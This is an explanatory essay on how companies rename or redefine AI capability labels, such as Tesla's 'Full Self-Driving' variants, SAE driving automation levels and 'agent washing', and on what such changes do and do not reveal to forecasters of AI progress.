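# Quiet Relabeling of Capability Claims as Evidence About AI Progress

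## Capability labels and the ways they change

Tesla used to sell a driving package called "Full Self-Driving Capability". Electrek's *Tesla self-driving promises are getting weaker on new cars* reported that in 2024 Tesla's online order page began to offer "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" instead. The new name covers only a car that drives while its owner watches the road, and drops the earlier implication that the car would one day drive with nobody watching.

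A capability label is a product name, an autonomy level or a defined term from which the public learns what an AI system can do. Relabeling is any change to such a label or to its stated definition, whether or not the system has changed. A company may relabel, for example, because a system has fallen short of its name, because a regulator requires it, because the company wants to set itself apart from a competitor, or because the system has improved. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to tell these reasons apart, because the same edit to a web page can mean different things about the technology.

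### Why forecasters meet so many labels

Developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, describes an information asymmetry in which people who deal with firms find their technical claims hard to verify. Independent tests narrow the gap for some systems. But a forecaster who wants to know how often a driver must take over, or how much of the work human staff do behind the scenes of an "autonomous" service, often has to start from the developer's description.

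The same developers profit from optimism. Tesla typically charges $99 a month for its driving software, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) calls the product a significant financial driver for the car business. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability, is a similar case. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the term's usefulness while the company continues to raise money on the promise of building AGI. The person choosing the word is therefore not neutral, though a financial interest does not make a claim false, as Aguilera Briones also points out, and it proves nothing about motive.

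A company's lawyers also have reason to prefer modest labels, because a company that promises autonomy may end up owing it to its customers. Electrek's *Tesla changes meaning of ‘Full Self-Driving’, gives up on promise of autonomy* found a striking difference between how Tesla discusses autonomy with customers and investors and how it does so in court filings and binding documents. A forecaster can therefore find a strong label and a weak one for the same system on the same day, even though the system has not changed.

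A more innocent reason that labels overstate what systems can do is that developers often name a system for its goal. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the roboticist Robin Murphy's maxim that any deployed robot will fall short of the autonomy its builders were aiming for. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured regularity. If it is even roughly right, though, a product named for its goal will ship with a name that overstates what it can do, and the name will stay inaccurate until the system catches up or someone changes it.

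### Kinds of change

The plainest kind is a new name. In October 2026 Tesla began to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites.

A qualifier limits a name without replacing it. "Supervised", "Beta" and "Preview" are all qualifiers, but they limit different things. In spring 2024, Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the name of its driving software, as Stumpf (2024) reported on 1 April in *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised*. "Beta" marks a product as unfinished and leaves its eventual ability open, whereas "Supervised" describes what the driver has to do. Even so, a note on Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says that "currently enabled features" require active supervision, and "currently" leaves some room for more later.

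In a redefinition, a label stays the same but its meaning changes. Tesla's board asked shareholders to approve a pay plan for chief executive Elon Musk that included ten million active subscriptions to "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) as one of its milestones. The plan defined FSD as an advanced driving system capable of "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". Electrek observed that software that needs constant supervision could easily fit that description. Because the definition includes "or similar", a system that never reaches autonomy can still count. Redefinitions are the hardest label changes to catch because anyone who tracks only the name will miss them.

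A label can also move up or down a scale. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 under SAE International's J3016 standard. According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021), a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, a Level 3 system needs the driver only when it issues a request to intervene, and a Level 5 system can drive anywhere without help. Musk promised "level 5" on all cars built since 2016, according to Electrek, but *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) classes the product Tesla sells as Level 2. The same paper quotes guidance from the US road safety regulator that an average driver may see no difference between a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 one. The two levels differ largely in the driver's role, so a promotion from 2 to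 3 may reflect a company's willingness to accept responsibility as much as any new ability.

Narrower scope is easier to overlook. Here the company shrinks the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers designed the system for. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the talks that produced the new European name also led Tesla and Germany's transport ministry to agree that the car may exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Lambert cites a Reuters report that the version Dutch regulators approved in April allows up to 50%. Only the speed cap requires Tesla to change the software, but the new name made the headlines.

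Finally, a company can give an old product a more ambitious name. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, describes vendors who rebrand AI assistants, chatbots and scripted office automation as "agents", a word for software that pursues goals with some independence. It estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors are genuine. A forecaster who measured progress by counting agent products would therefore include some that had only been renamed.

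### What makes a change quiet

A relabeling is quiet when the company overwrites the old page without announcing the change or adding a dated notice beside the new wording. Later visitors cannot tell from the page that the label was ever different. An online order page is a natural place for this, because it is meant to show what customers can buy today and keeps no history.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has warned companies about a similar practice. Its guidance, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), cautions that quietly changing terms of service could be unfair or deceptive. Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) quotes the guidance, which objects to firms that loosen their data practices and inform customers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The FTC was writing about personal data, and the guidance does not extend to product names.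 Its wording is still useful here because a change can be surreptitious, meaning that it escapes notice, without being retroactive, meaning that it alters something people have already relied on.

Retroactive changes are especially damaging to forecasts. Suppose someone predicted in 2020 that "Full Self-Driving" would be on sale within five years, meaning a car that needs no driver. If the term comes to cover a supervised system in the meantime, the prediction can look correct even though no such car went on sale. Customers face a similar problem. Electrek argued that owners who bought from 2016 onwards had clearly been promised unsupervised driving, and that later buyers would find such a promise harder to prove.

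A relabeling can be more or less quiet depending on where one looks. Germany's transport ministry published a statement on 6 October 2026 explaining why it considered the old name misleading, so the reason for the European change is on the public record. On Tesla's German site, the old address now redirects to the new page, and Lambert found the sales pitch otherwise much the same, including the claim that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and a closing section on the autonomous future. Someone who followed only the company's site could have missed the change. That is not evidence that Tesla meant to hide it, since companies often rewrite web pages and most edits need no announcement.

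### Autonowashing, AI washing and agent washing

Critics have several words for inflated labels, all modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look less harmful to the environment than it is.

Liza Dixon proposed the term "autonowashing" in *Autonowashing* (2020) for the gap between how people present vehicle automation and what the systems can do. Autonowashing means making unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly autonomous product needs, according to the full definition, which O'Toole (2021), in *Word*, copied to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Dixon says the usual aim is competitive advantage, but people who unknowingly pass on a false belief about a car's abilities are also autonowashing, so the term can cover journalists and enthusiastic owners. Besides being misleading, such claims raise safety concerns.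 Shneiderman wrote that Tesla's older name "Autopilot" suggests more capability than the car has, and that this can make drivers less vigilant.

Critics who say a name overstates a system's capability face a difficulty, because people use the words in these names loosely. Fernández Llorca found that industry, academia and the media use "automated", "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" interchangeably. In his analysis, "self-driving" does not specify a level of automation or rule out a driver in the seat. If he is right, the problem with "Full Self-Driving" is mostly the word "Full".

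AI washing is a broader term that applies beyond cars. It means overstating how much AI a company or product uses, or what that AI can do. Elsayed's examples are a firm that rebrands a rules-based workflow as "AI-powered" and a firm that advertises a service as fully autonomous when people still do part of the work. Some researchers also use the term for understatement. In *AI-washing* (2025), consumers judged companies that hid their use of AI more harshly than companies that truthfully denied using it, but false boasting about AI had no effect on their judgments. A possible explanation in the study is that people now expect exaggeration. If the result holds outside the experiment, customers give companies little reason to choose a modest label to begin with.

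Agent washing means selling chatbots, assistants or scripted automation as "AI agents" when they lack the abilities the name implies. The charge again depends on how "agent" is defined. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) notes that anything that does anything is an agent in the most basic sense, while more recent definitions of "agentic AI" require greater autonomy. A vendor can therefore be guilty of agent washing under the newer definition even if its label is accurate in the older textbook sense.

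These words all describe overstatement at one moment, which one can detect by comparing a label with a system on a single day. Relabeling is a change over time, so detecting it requires the label from two dates. A name that overstates from the first day and never changes is autonowashing without relabeling. A company that adds "Supervised" to an inflated name has relabeled its product and made the label more accurate. A label can also become true without an edit if the system improves. Overstatement and relabeling overlap most in agent washing, which Gartner defines as a kind of rebranding. In general, though, relabeling is not always an admission that the old label was inflated, and an unchanged label may still be inaccurate.

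### The AI effect

People who doubt AI progress change definitions too. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once machines have it. Chess is the standard example. Many people regarded it as a mark of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. After that, critics attributed the win to brute-force calculation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the pattern in its best-known form, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and *Validity Is What You Need* says this still holds. A forecaster who does this will underestimate progress, because they stop counting each ability once machines have it.

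The experimental evidence supports only part of this story. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes work by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who had about 800 people read an article on either advances in AI or the attributes of trees, then rate how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. The researchers had also expected them to give lower ratings to abilities that humans share with AI, such as logic and language, but they did not. The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, which is not quite the same as being intelligent.

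Critics sometimes have a good reason to revise a test. Deep Blue could play chess and do almost nothing else, so its victory was evidence that chess was a poorer test of general intelligence than people had supposed. For disputes about AGI, Aguilera Briones offers a way to distinguish learning that a test is bad from abandoning it because a machine passed it. The threshold should be fixed before anyone sees the results, changes should leave an audit trail, results under earlier versions should remain interpretable, and a revision should apply only to future cases. A developer who loosens a term after seeing the results so that a product qualifies fails this standard, as does a critic who tightens one so that it doesn't.

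Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition, even when nobody disputes the facts about the system. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already amount to AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition tested, the claim passed under the one based on task performance and failed under three others. The fifth, based on the replacement of human labour, gave no clear answer without data on jobs. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another judge might reach different verdicts.

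Both developers and their critics can change a definition. A forecaster who notices a change has to ask whether it is evidence about progress, and if so, whose. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the change would be if progress had stalled than if it had not, a comparison known as a likelihood ratio. Tesla's new European name is probably weak evidence, because Tesla offered it during talks about approval and a driver had to supervise the system under both the old name and the new one. The word "Supervised" on a Tesla product is also evidence mainly about Tesla. Its relevance to other carmakers, or to AI in general, depends on how much their systems have in common with Tesla's.

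## The levels of driving automation and how companies use them

Companies choose their own product names, so a forecaster might prefer to track the levels of driving automation, which engineers define outside any one company. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of the J3016 standard, defines these levels. SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and other specialists, wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The levels are far more exact than a name like "Autopilot". They describe how the manufacturer has divided the driving between the machine and a person, but can easily be mistaken for a score of how well the machine drives.

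### From the driving task to a level

The classification starts from the "dynamic driving task", meaning everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. The task has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, signals and the horn. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave.

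Monitoring and responding are together called "object and event detection and response", and they account for much of the difficulty of automating driving. In 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm, that systems could steer and control speed but could not yet combine this with complete detection and response. For example, a car may hold its lane for hours and still fail to react when something falls off the truck ahead.

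Fallback is the response when a component fails or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as one on the hard shoulder. Fallback is a separate ability from driving, so a system might handle a motorway traffic jam well and still need a human to steer around a crash scene.

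A driving system's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to work in, can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

These elements determine the level. A system that neither steers nor controls speed on a sustained basis is Level 0, and one that does one or the other is Level 1. A system that does both at once is at least Level 2. If it also handles all the detection and response, it is at least Level 3, and if it can also perform the fallback whenever necessary, it is at least Level 4. A system that does all this in an unlimited operational design domain is Level 5.

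| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operating conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Conventional cruise control |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | General Motors' Super Cruise |
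| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, paused in 2026 |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited | None |

Conventional cruise control and automatic emergency braking are both Level 0, the first because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic and the second because it acts only for a moment. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but a camera checks that they are still watching the road. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver, but only within limits, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) describes the remaining step to full automation as hard. A Level 5 system would have to drive anywhere that a typically skilled person reasonably could, though it could pull over and wait during a white-out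 snowstorm.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is strict. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it prompts the human to take over, and it may sometimes be able to park itself on the shoulder. If it cannot do so every time, for example because a bridge has no shoulder, it is still Level 3.

The levels also apply to individual features rather than whole cars, which Fernández Llorca says people commonly get wrong. One car can have a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 parking feature. "A Level 4 car" usually means a car with at least one Level 4 feature, which could be valet parking.

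### Why a level is not a score

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level, which expresses what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the human. Nobody measures the level, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could conclusively establish it. Outsiders can dispute the level a manufacturer assigns. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that under the US government's 2016 policy, manufacturers were to determine their own systems' levels, and the road safety regulator would review them and tell a company if it disagreed.

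Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not drop to Level 4. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the one who must be ready to take over, because the design gives them that role.

SAE International treats the level numbers as names for different arrangements, and rejects the inference that Level 4 is "better" than Level 2. It gives the example of driverless airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. Similarly, a system that drives well almost everywhere is still Level 2 if the manufacturer requires the driver to supervise it.

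A level therefore describes a feature properly only together with its operational design domain. SAE International calls this combination a usage specification. A forecaster could still be misled by reading the domain's boundaries as technical limits, since SAE International notes that manufacturers may set them for business reasons, including revenue and managing risk.

Companies have a reason not to overstate a system's level. Wendling warned that a company that promises Level 3 but delivers a system that needs constant attention exposes itself to serious liability, and that competitors would probably point out the discrepancy. Understating the level is less risky for the company, because at Level 2 the driver must still watch the road. Claiming a high level is therefore a stronger commitment than using an ambitious product name, but a system with a low level may be considerably more capable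 than that level requires.

### Four editions of the standard

The standard has changed several times, so what "Level 4" means in a forecast depends on the edition it refers to. SAE International published the first edition in January 2014 as an information report, which is less formal than the later "recommended practice". SAE largely took its levels from a scheme published by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added Level 5, full automation, which the German scheme did not include.

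SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the levels from the 2014 version. It sharpened the differences among Levels 0 to 2, explained what the scheme covers, and made "operational design domain" the preferred term for many uses of the vaguer "driving mode". It also changed "automated driving systems" in the title, a term the 2016 text applies only to Levels 3 to 5, to "driving automation systems", which includes Levels 1 and 2.

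The next edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), added "driver support feature" as a general term for Levels 1 and 2. It also defined "driverless operation", because people were using "driverless vehicle" for cars that needed a driver for part or all of a trip. The committee debated whether a vehicle built to run without an onboard driver could be Level 3 if someone elsewhere was ready to take over, but left the question for the following edition.

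The 2021 edition allows such vehicles and distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, and the system continues to do all the driving. In remote driving, the person performs some or all of the driving task in real time, which SAE International does not count as driving automation. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car is Level 3 if someone in an operations centre steers it around with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. Passengers would see the same thing in both cases, so a forecaster would need to know what the remote staff can do, which a company may not publish.

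*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift over the standard's first ten years from technical vocabulary to human roles, and then to fleets and remote assistance centres. Comparing the editions directly is the safer way to date a redefinition, because summaries of the changes can be wrong. Open Road Law Blog, for example, listed the "driver support" wording as new in 2021, although the term is in the 2018 text.

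SAE International also advises against "autonomous" and "self-driving", two words the industry favours. Roboticists used "autonomous" for systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, and the word later spread to all kinds of automation. SAE International and Fernández Llorca both find "self-driving" ambiguous, because people use it both for cars with no driver and for systems that do only part of the driving. Fernández Llorca would keep "autonomous", but only for the highest levels. SAE International objects that a car which relies on outside communication is cooperative rather than autonomous. Fernández Llorca replies that a car is no less autonomous if it learns the colour of a traffic light by radio instead of by camera. Both positions would rule out calling a Level 2 system autonomous.

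The April 2021 edition of J3016 has no published successor. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the joint version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. A revision began in August 2023 and has a committee draft number, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. China has issued its own recommended national standard for driving automation levels, which eleven carmakers and suppliers helped draft, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). It is a counterpart to J3016, not a replacement, so the level a Chinese company claims may be based on that standard instead.

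### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Carmakers, suppliers and journalists have added levels of their own. "Level 2+" usually refers to driver assistance that does more than keep a car in its lane at a set distance from the one ahead. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) uses the term for BMW's newer system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Mercedes-Benz calls its MB.Drive Assist Pro "Level 2++". It combines driver assistance with navigation and can take a car from door to door under supervision, much like Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". No standard defines either term, so one company's "Level 2+" may differ from another's.

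The terms address a real gap, because Level 2 includes both a simple motorway system that steers and keeps its distance and one that handles city junctions and changes lanes by itself. Buyers and anyone measuring progress would want to tell these apart. S&P Global Mobility describes an industry that has adopted Level 2+ "as a destination in itself", with companies in China moving especially fast. If much of the improvement in driving software is happening within Level 2, a forecaster who tracks only the level number will miss it.

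SAE International nevertheless rules out fractional and qualified levels. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that "there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus". She reasoned that the person in the driver's seat either has to pay attention or does not, and that a system that drives by itself except when it makes a mistake still needs someone watching. Unlike "Supervised", which limits the claim of the name it follows, "+" enlarges the claim by suggesting that the car is partway to Level 3. A driver could reasonably conclude that partial attention is enough, which is dangerous because the duty to watch the road is the same at "2++" as at 2. A better system may make it harder to keep watching, because the driver has to intervene less often.

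The case against labels such as "Level 2+" is stronger than the case for them, because the standard already has a way to express differences between Level 2 features. A company can state that a feature is Level 2 and list the roads, speeds and manoeuvres it covers. This is less catchy, but it tells the buyer more and keeps it clear who is responsible for watching the road.

### BMW and Mercedes-Benz step back from Level 3

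In early 2026, both German carmakers that offered Level 3 to private buyers withdrew it from their new flagship models. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January that Mercedes-Benz had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot. In February, the German magazine Automobilwoche reported that BMW would drop its "Personal Pilot L3" from the revised 7 Series. BMW confirmed this in March, according to BMWBlog.

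BMW's Level 3 system let drivers read emails while the car drove, but only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. It did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C. It cost €6,000 according to electrive, though BMWBlog found it listed in Germany at €5,110. BMW replaced it with a Level 2 system that costs €1,450 in the iX3. The new system can drive hands-free at up to 130 km/h and change lanes after the driver confirms with a glance, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

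BMW said that demand was too low for the option to be profitable, and that it would return to higher levels of automation when it had a workable business model. Cost contributed to the problem, since the Level 3 system needed expensive lidar (laser-based sensors) and, according to Carscoops, high-performance computing and extra validation. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) questions whether demand and profit fully explain the decision. It cites the system's narrow operational design domain and argues that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing control back to a human.

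Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot reached 95 km/h in Germany, but in the United States it was limited to 40 mph and worked only in California and Nevada. The company told WardsAuto that it had reassessed US regulation, which requires state-by-state approval, and the system's value to customers. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and supplier changes. Drive Pilot's Level 2++ replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, handles complex city traffic but lacks the backup systems that would let the car keep driving safely after a failure. WardsAuto reports that moving to Level 3 would mainly require duplicate steering, braking and power systems. Mercedes-Benz plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and is testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that the company has given no date for the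 return of the higher levels and does not expect them in this generation of the S-Class.

A forecaster who followed only the level numbers would record two steps backwards, which is correct for drivers who wanted to read emails. But the lower level does not mean that BMW's software got worse, since its Level 2 system works at more than twice the speed of the Level 3 system it replaced. Weak demand is harder to separate from weak technology, because few people will pay thousands of euros for a system that stops working when it rains. Demand might have been quite different if BMW had been able to offer the same freedom at 130 km/h in most weather. The withdrawals are therefore some evidence that Level 3 was harder to make useful than its sellers had hoped, but much weaker evidence about robotaxis, which do not have to hand control back to a distracted owner.

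### An employee in the passenger seat

Suppose a company runs a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the front passenger seat who has a button that stops the car. The taxi's level of driving automation matters to people following a prediction market on Tesla's robotaxis, among others.

A driving feature can be Level 2 even when the driver's seat is empty. SAE International defines a "remote driver" as anyone who can operate a vehicle without sitting at its steering wheel and pedals, including someone inside the vehicle. For example, the user of a parking feature might sit in the back seat and hold down a button while watching for obstacles. If a dog runs in front of the car, the user lets go and the car stops. The feature is Level 2 because the user completes the detection and response.

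The taxi company's employee may be doing much the same job. The taxi is Level 2 if the design depends on the employee to watch the road and press the button when the system misses something. It is Level 3 if the employee can ignore the road but must take over when the system asks. A stop button alone would hardly be enough for Level 3, because the employee must be able to operate the vehicle. The taxi is Level 4 if the system handles all the detection and response and can always reach a safe stop unaided. The employee is then a passenger, and the button doesn't change the level, since SAE International allows for passengers in such vehicles to have an emergency stop lever.

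According to SAE International, a feature that the manufacturer designed for Level 4 in its production version should not be classified as Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it. A company can therefore describe its taxi as Level 4 while an employee watches every junction and steps in when something goes wrong. To an onlooker, a finished Level 2 service and an unfinished Level 4 one could look identical. They differ only in what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, which is difficult for an outsider to check.

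The employee's written instructions would show whether watching the road is part of the job, and a record of button presses would show how often the system needed help. It would also help to know whether the car can pull over by itself after a failure, and whether remote staff drive it or only advise it. The clearest evidence that the car can drive itself would be the same service running with no employee in the car and nobody driving it remotely. Keeping the employee on board would not prove that the car needs one, because a company may do so out of caution. Until those facts are available, a forecaster should record the company's declared level and the employee's actual job separately.

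## Tesla's changing names for its driving software

Over ten years, Tesla's names for its driving software have become more modest, while the software has become much better. In October 2016, the company used the words "full self-driving" to promote cars that at first lacked even automatic emergency braking. In late 2026, its software can follow a route across a city and park at the end, and Tesla's Chinese and European websites offer it as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

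The table lists the changes in order. For years Tesla used one name for the package customers bought and another for the software it installed in their cars, so 2024 has two rows.

| Date | Old wording | New wording | The software at the time | Pressure just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | "Autopilot", which stayed in use | "Full self-driving hardware" in all new cars; a package named "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Driver assistance, with some features missing from new cars | Setbacks with Tesla's driving software |
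| Spring 2024, software | "Full Self-Driving Beta" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Version 12: turns, lane changes and navigation under supervision | Criticism from a US safety official; a complaint in California |
| 2024, order page | "Full Self-Driving Capability" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | As above | As above |
| By September 2025, China | "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving" | "Intelligent Assisted Driving" | Supervised driving | Strict Chinese regulators |
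| September 2025, pay award | "FSD" as full autonomy, to come through updates | "FSD" as a system with "autonomous or similar functionality" | Supervised driving | A new pay plan for the chief executive |
| Early 2026 | "Autopilot" | No replacement | Steering and speed control under supervision | A California order |
| May 2026, mainland China | "Intelligent Assisted Driving" | "Tesla Assisted Driving" | Supervised driving | Strict Chinese regulators |
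| October 2026, Europe | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | "Tesla Assisted Driving" | Supervised driving, more restricted than in the US | German objections; a coming EU vote |

### The hardware claim of October 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it produced would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The hardware consisted of eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. Burgess (2016) reported in *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* that the software to use it would not arrive until 2017.

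The Drive reported that Musk described the hardware as fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy". When Tesla made this claim, its most ambitious, its newest cars could do less than the ones they replaced. They would at first lack automatic emergency braking, lane holding, active cruise control and collision warnings, which Tesla planned to switch on remotely later.

Musk did distinguish the hardware from the software, telling reporters that validating the software and getting regulatory approval would take time, according to Ferris (2016), in *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*. He also set the goal of a fully autonomous demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York. Press coverage did not always make this distinction between hardware and software clear. Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, mentioned Tesla's earlier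 hurdles with its driving software, but the headline used "tech" in place of "hardware". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprinted the announcement and assured readers that the cars would drive themselves.

Tesla later sold a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability", at a price that eventually reached $15,000. Buyers were to receive full autonomy through software updates, and Electrek reports that Musk has said every year since 2018 that it would arrive by the end of the year. The word "capability" was convenient because it can refer to what a car does today or what it might do later.

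### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

Musk had said that the driving software would leave beta with version 12. When Tesla dropped "Beta" from the name almost a year later, Stumpf judged that the company had kept this promise at least in name. In the release notes, Tesla told drivers that the car could change lanes, follow forks in a route, steer around other vehicles and turn left and right under their supervision. It also told them, "It does not make your vehicle autonomous." Outside those notes, Tesla had not publicly acknowledged the new name when Stumpf wrote.

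Stumpf offers two explanations. One is pressure from officials. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, had called Tesla's branding "misleading and irresponsible", and California's Department of Motor Vehicles had filed a false advertising complaint. The other is that Tesla had become satisfied enough with the software to release it widely. It was giving a free month to every owner whose car could run it, and most owners who commented on the latest versions were very pleased with them.

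Both explanations could be true. A forecaster who noticed that Tesla added "Supervised" but not that it dropped "Beta" would conclude that the company had scaled back its claims, and would miss a large improvement in the software.

The change on the order page mattered more to customers, because two people could now own the same model with the same software but have been promised quite different things.

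### A definition that fits any name

In September 2025, Tesla's board proposed a pay award for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. One of its milestones is ten million FSD subscriptions. The award defines FSD loosely enough to include a supervised system, and the definition applies "regardless of the marketing name used". Subscriptions to "Tesla Assisted Driving" therefore count the same as subscriptions to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so Tesla can rename the product without making the target harder to reach.

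New Atlas' *Has Tesla given up on autonomous driving?* (2025) pointed out that the board did not mention the SAE levels. A reference to Level 4, for example, would have excluded the existing product. The omission at least suggests that the board did not want the payment to depend on when autonomy arrives.

Electrek's further conclusion that Tesla had given up on its promise of autonomy is too strong. A pay contract defines what triggers a payment but leaves the company free to build something better. The award, which shareholders approved in November 2025, has a separate target of one million robotaxis in operation, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla has also put cars on the road without a supervising driver since then, which it would have had little reason to do if it had abandoned autonomy.

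### The end of "Autopilot"

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required Tesla to stop using the term "Autopilot" to market cars in the state. Tesla had used the name for about a decade. It avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by complying early in 2026, InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reported.

Tesla did more than the department had asked. It removed Autosteer, the lane-steering part of Autopilot, first from new Cybertrucks, then from its cheapest new models in late 2025, and from all new Model 3 and Model Y cars in January 2026. A Tesla spokesperson reportedly told a YouTuber that the company wanted more buyers to take the Full Self-Driving package. That would bring Musk closer to his subscription milestone.

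As a result, new cars came with less assistance as standard than cars sold a year earlier, although Tesla's best software was no worse. Tesla dropped the name because of California's order and probably removed the feature for sales reasons. Someone who saw both disappear within a few months could easily mistake the two changes for a single technical setback.

The old words also remained inside the car. In February 2026, Tesla was still telling US drivers to turn on the software through a menu labelled "Autopilot". The button they tapped to set off was labelled "Start Self-Driving", without the word "Supervised". A history of Tesla's names therefore has to cover screens and manuals as well as web pages.

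### "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China and Europe

Tesla first used the modest name in China. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* reported in May 2026 that Tesla's mainland website had begun to use 特斯拉辅助驾驶, or "Tesla Assisted Driving". The company had already removed "FSD" from the Chinese name, and now it replaced "Intelligent" with "Tesla". Electrek believes that Tesla made such changes to avoid attention from Chinese regulators, who tend to be stricter than American ones.

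Tesla also used the stronger name, "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), in some of its statements about China. In an English-language post that same week, it said FSD was available there. A month earlier, *The Future of Transport*, on Tesla's European website, had listed China among the markets for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also kept the stronger name in Hong Kong, which has its own traffic laws.

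| Tesla website | Name for the software | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | "Tesla Assisted Driving" (in Chinese) | May 2026 |
| Hong Kong, English | "Full Self-Driving" | May 2026 |
| Hong Kong, Chinese | "Fully automatic driving function" (in translation) | May 2026 |
| Germany and other European countries | "Tesla Assisted Driving" | October 2026 |
| United States | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | October 2026 |

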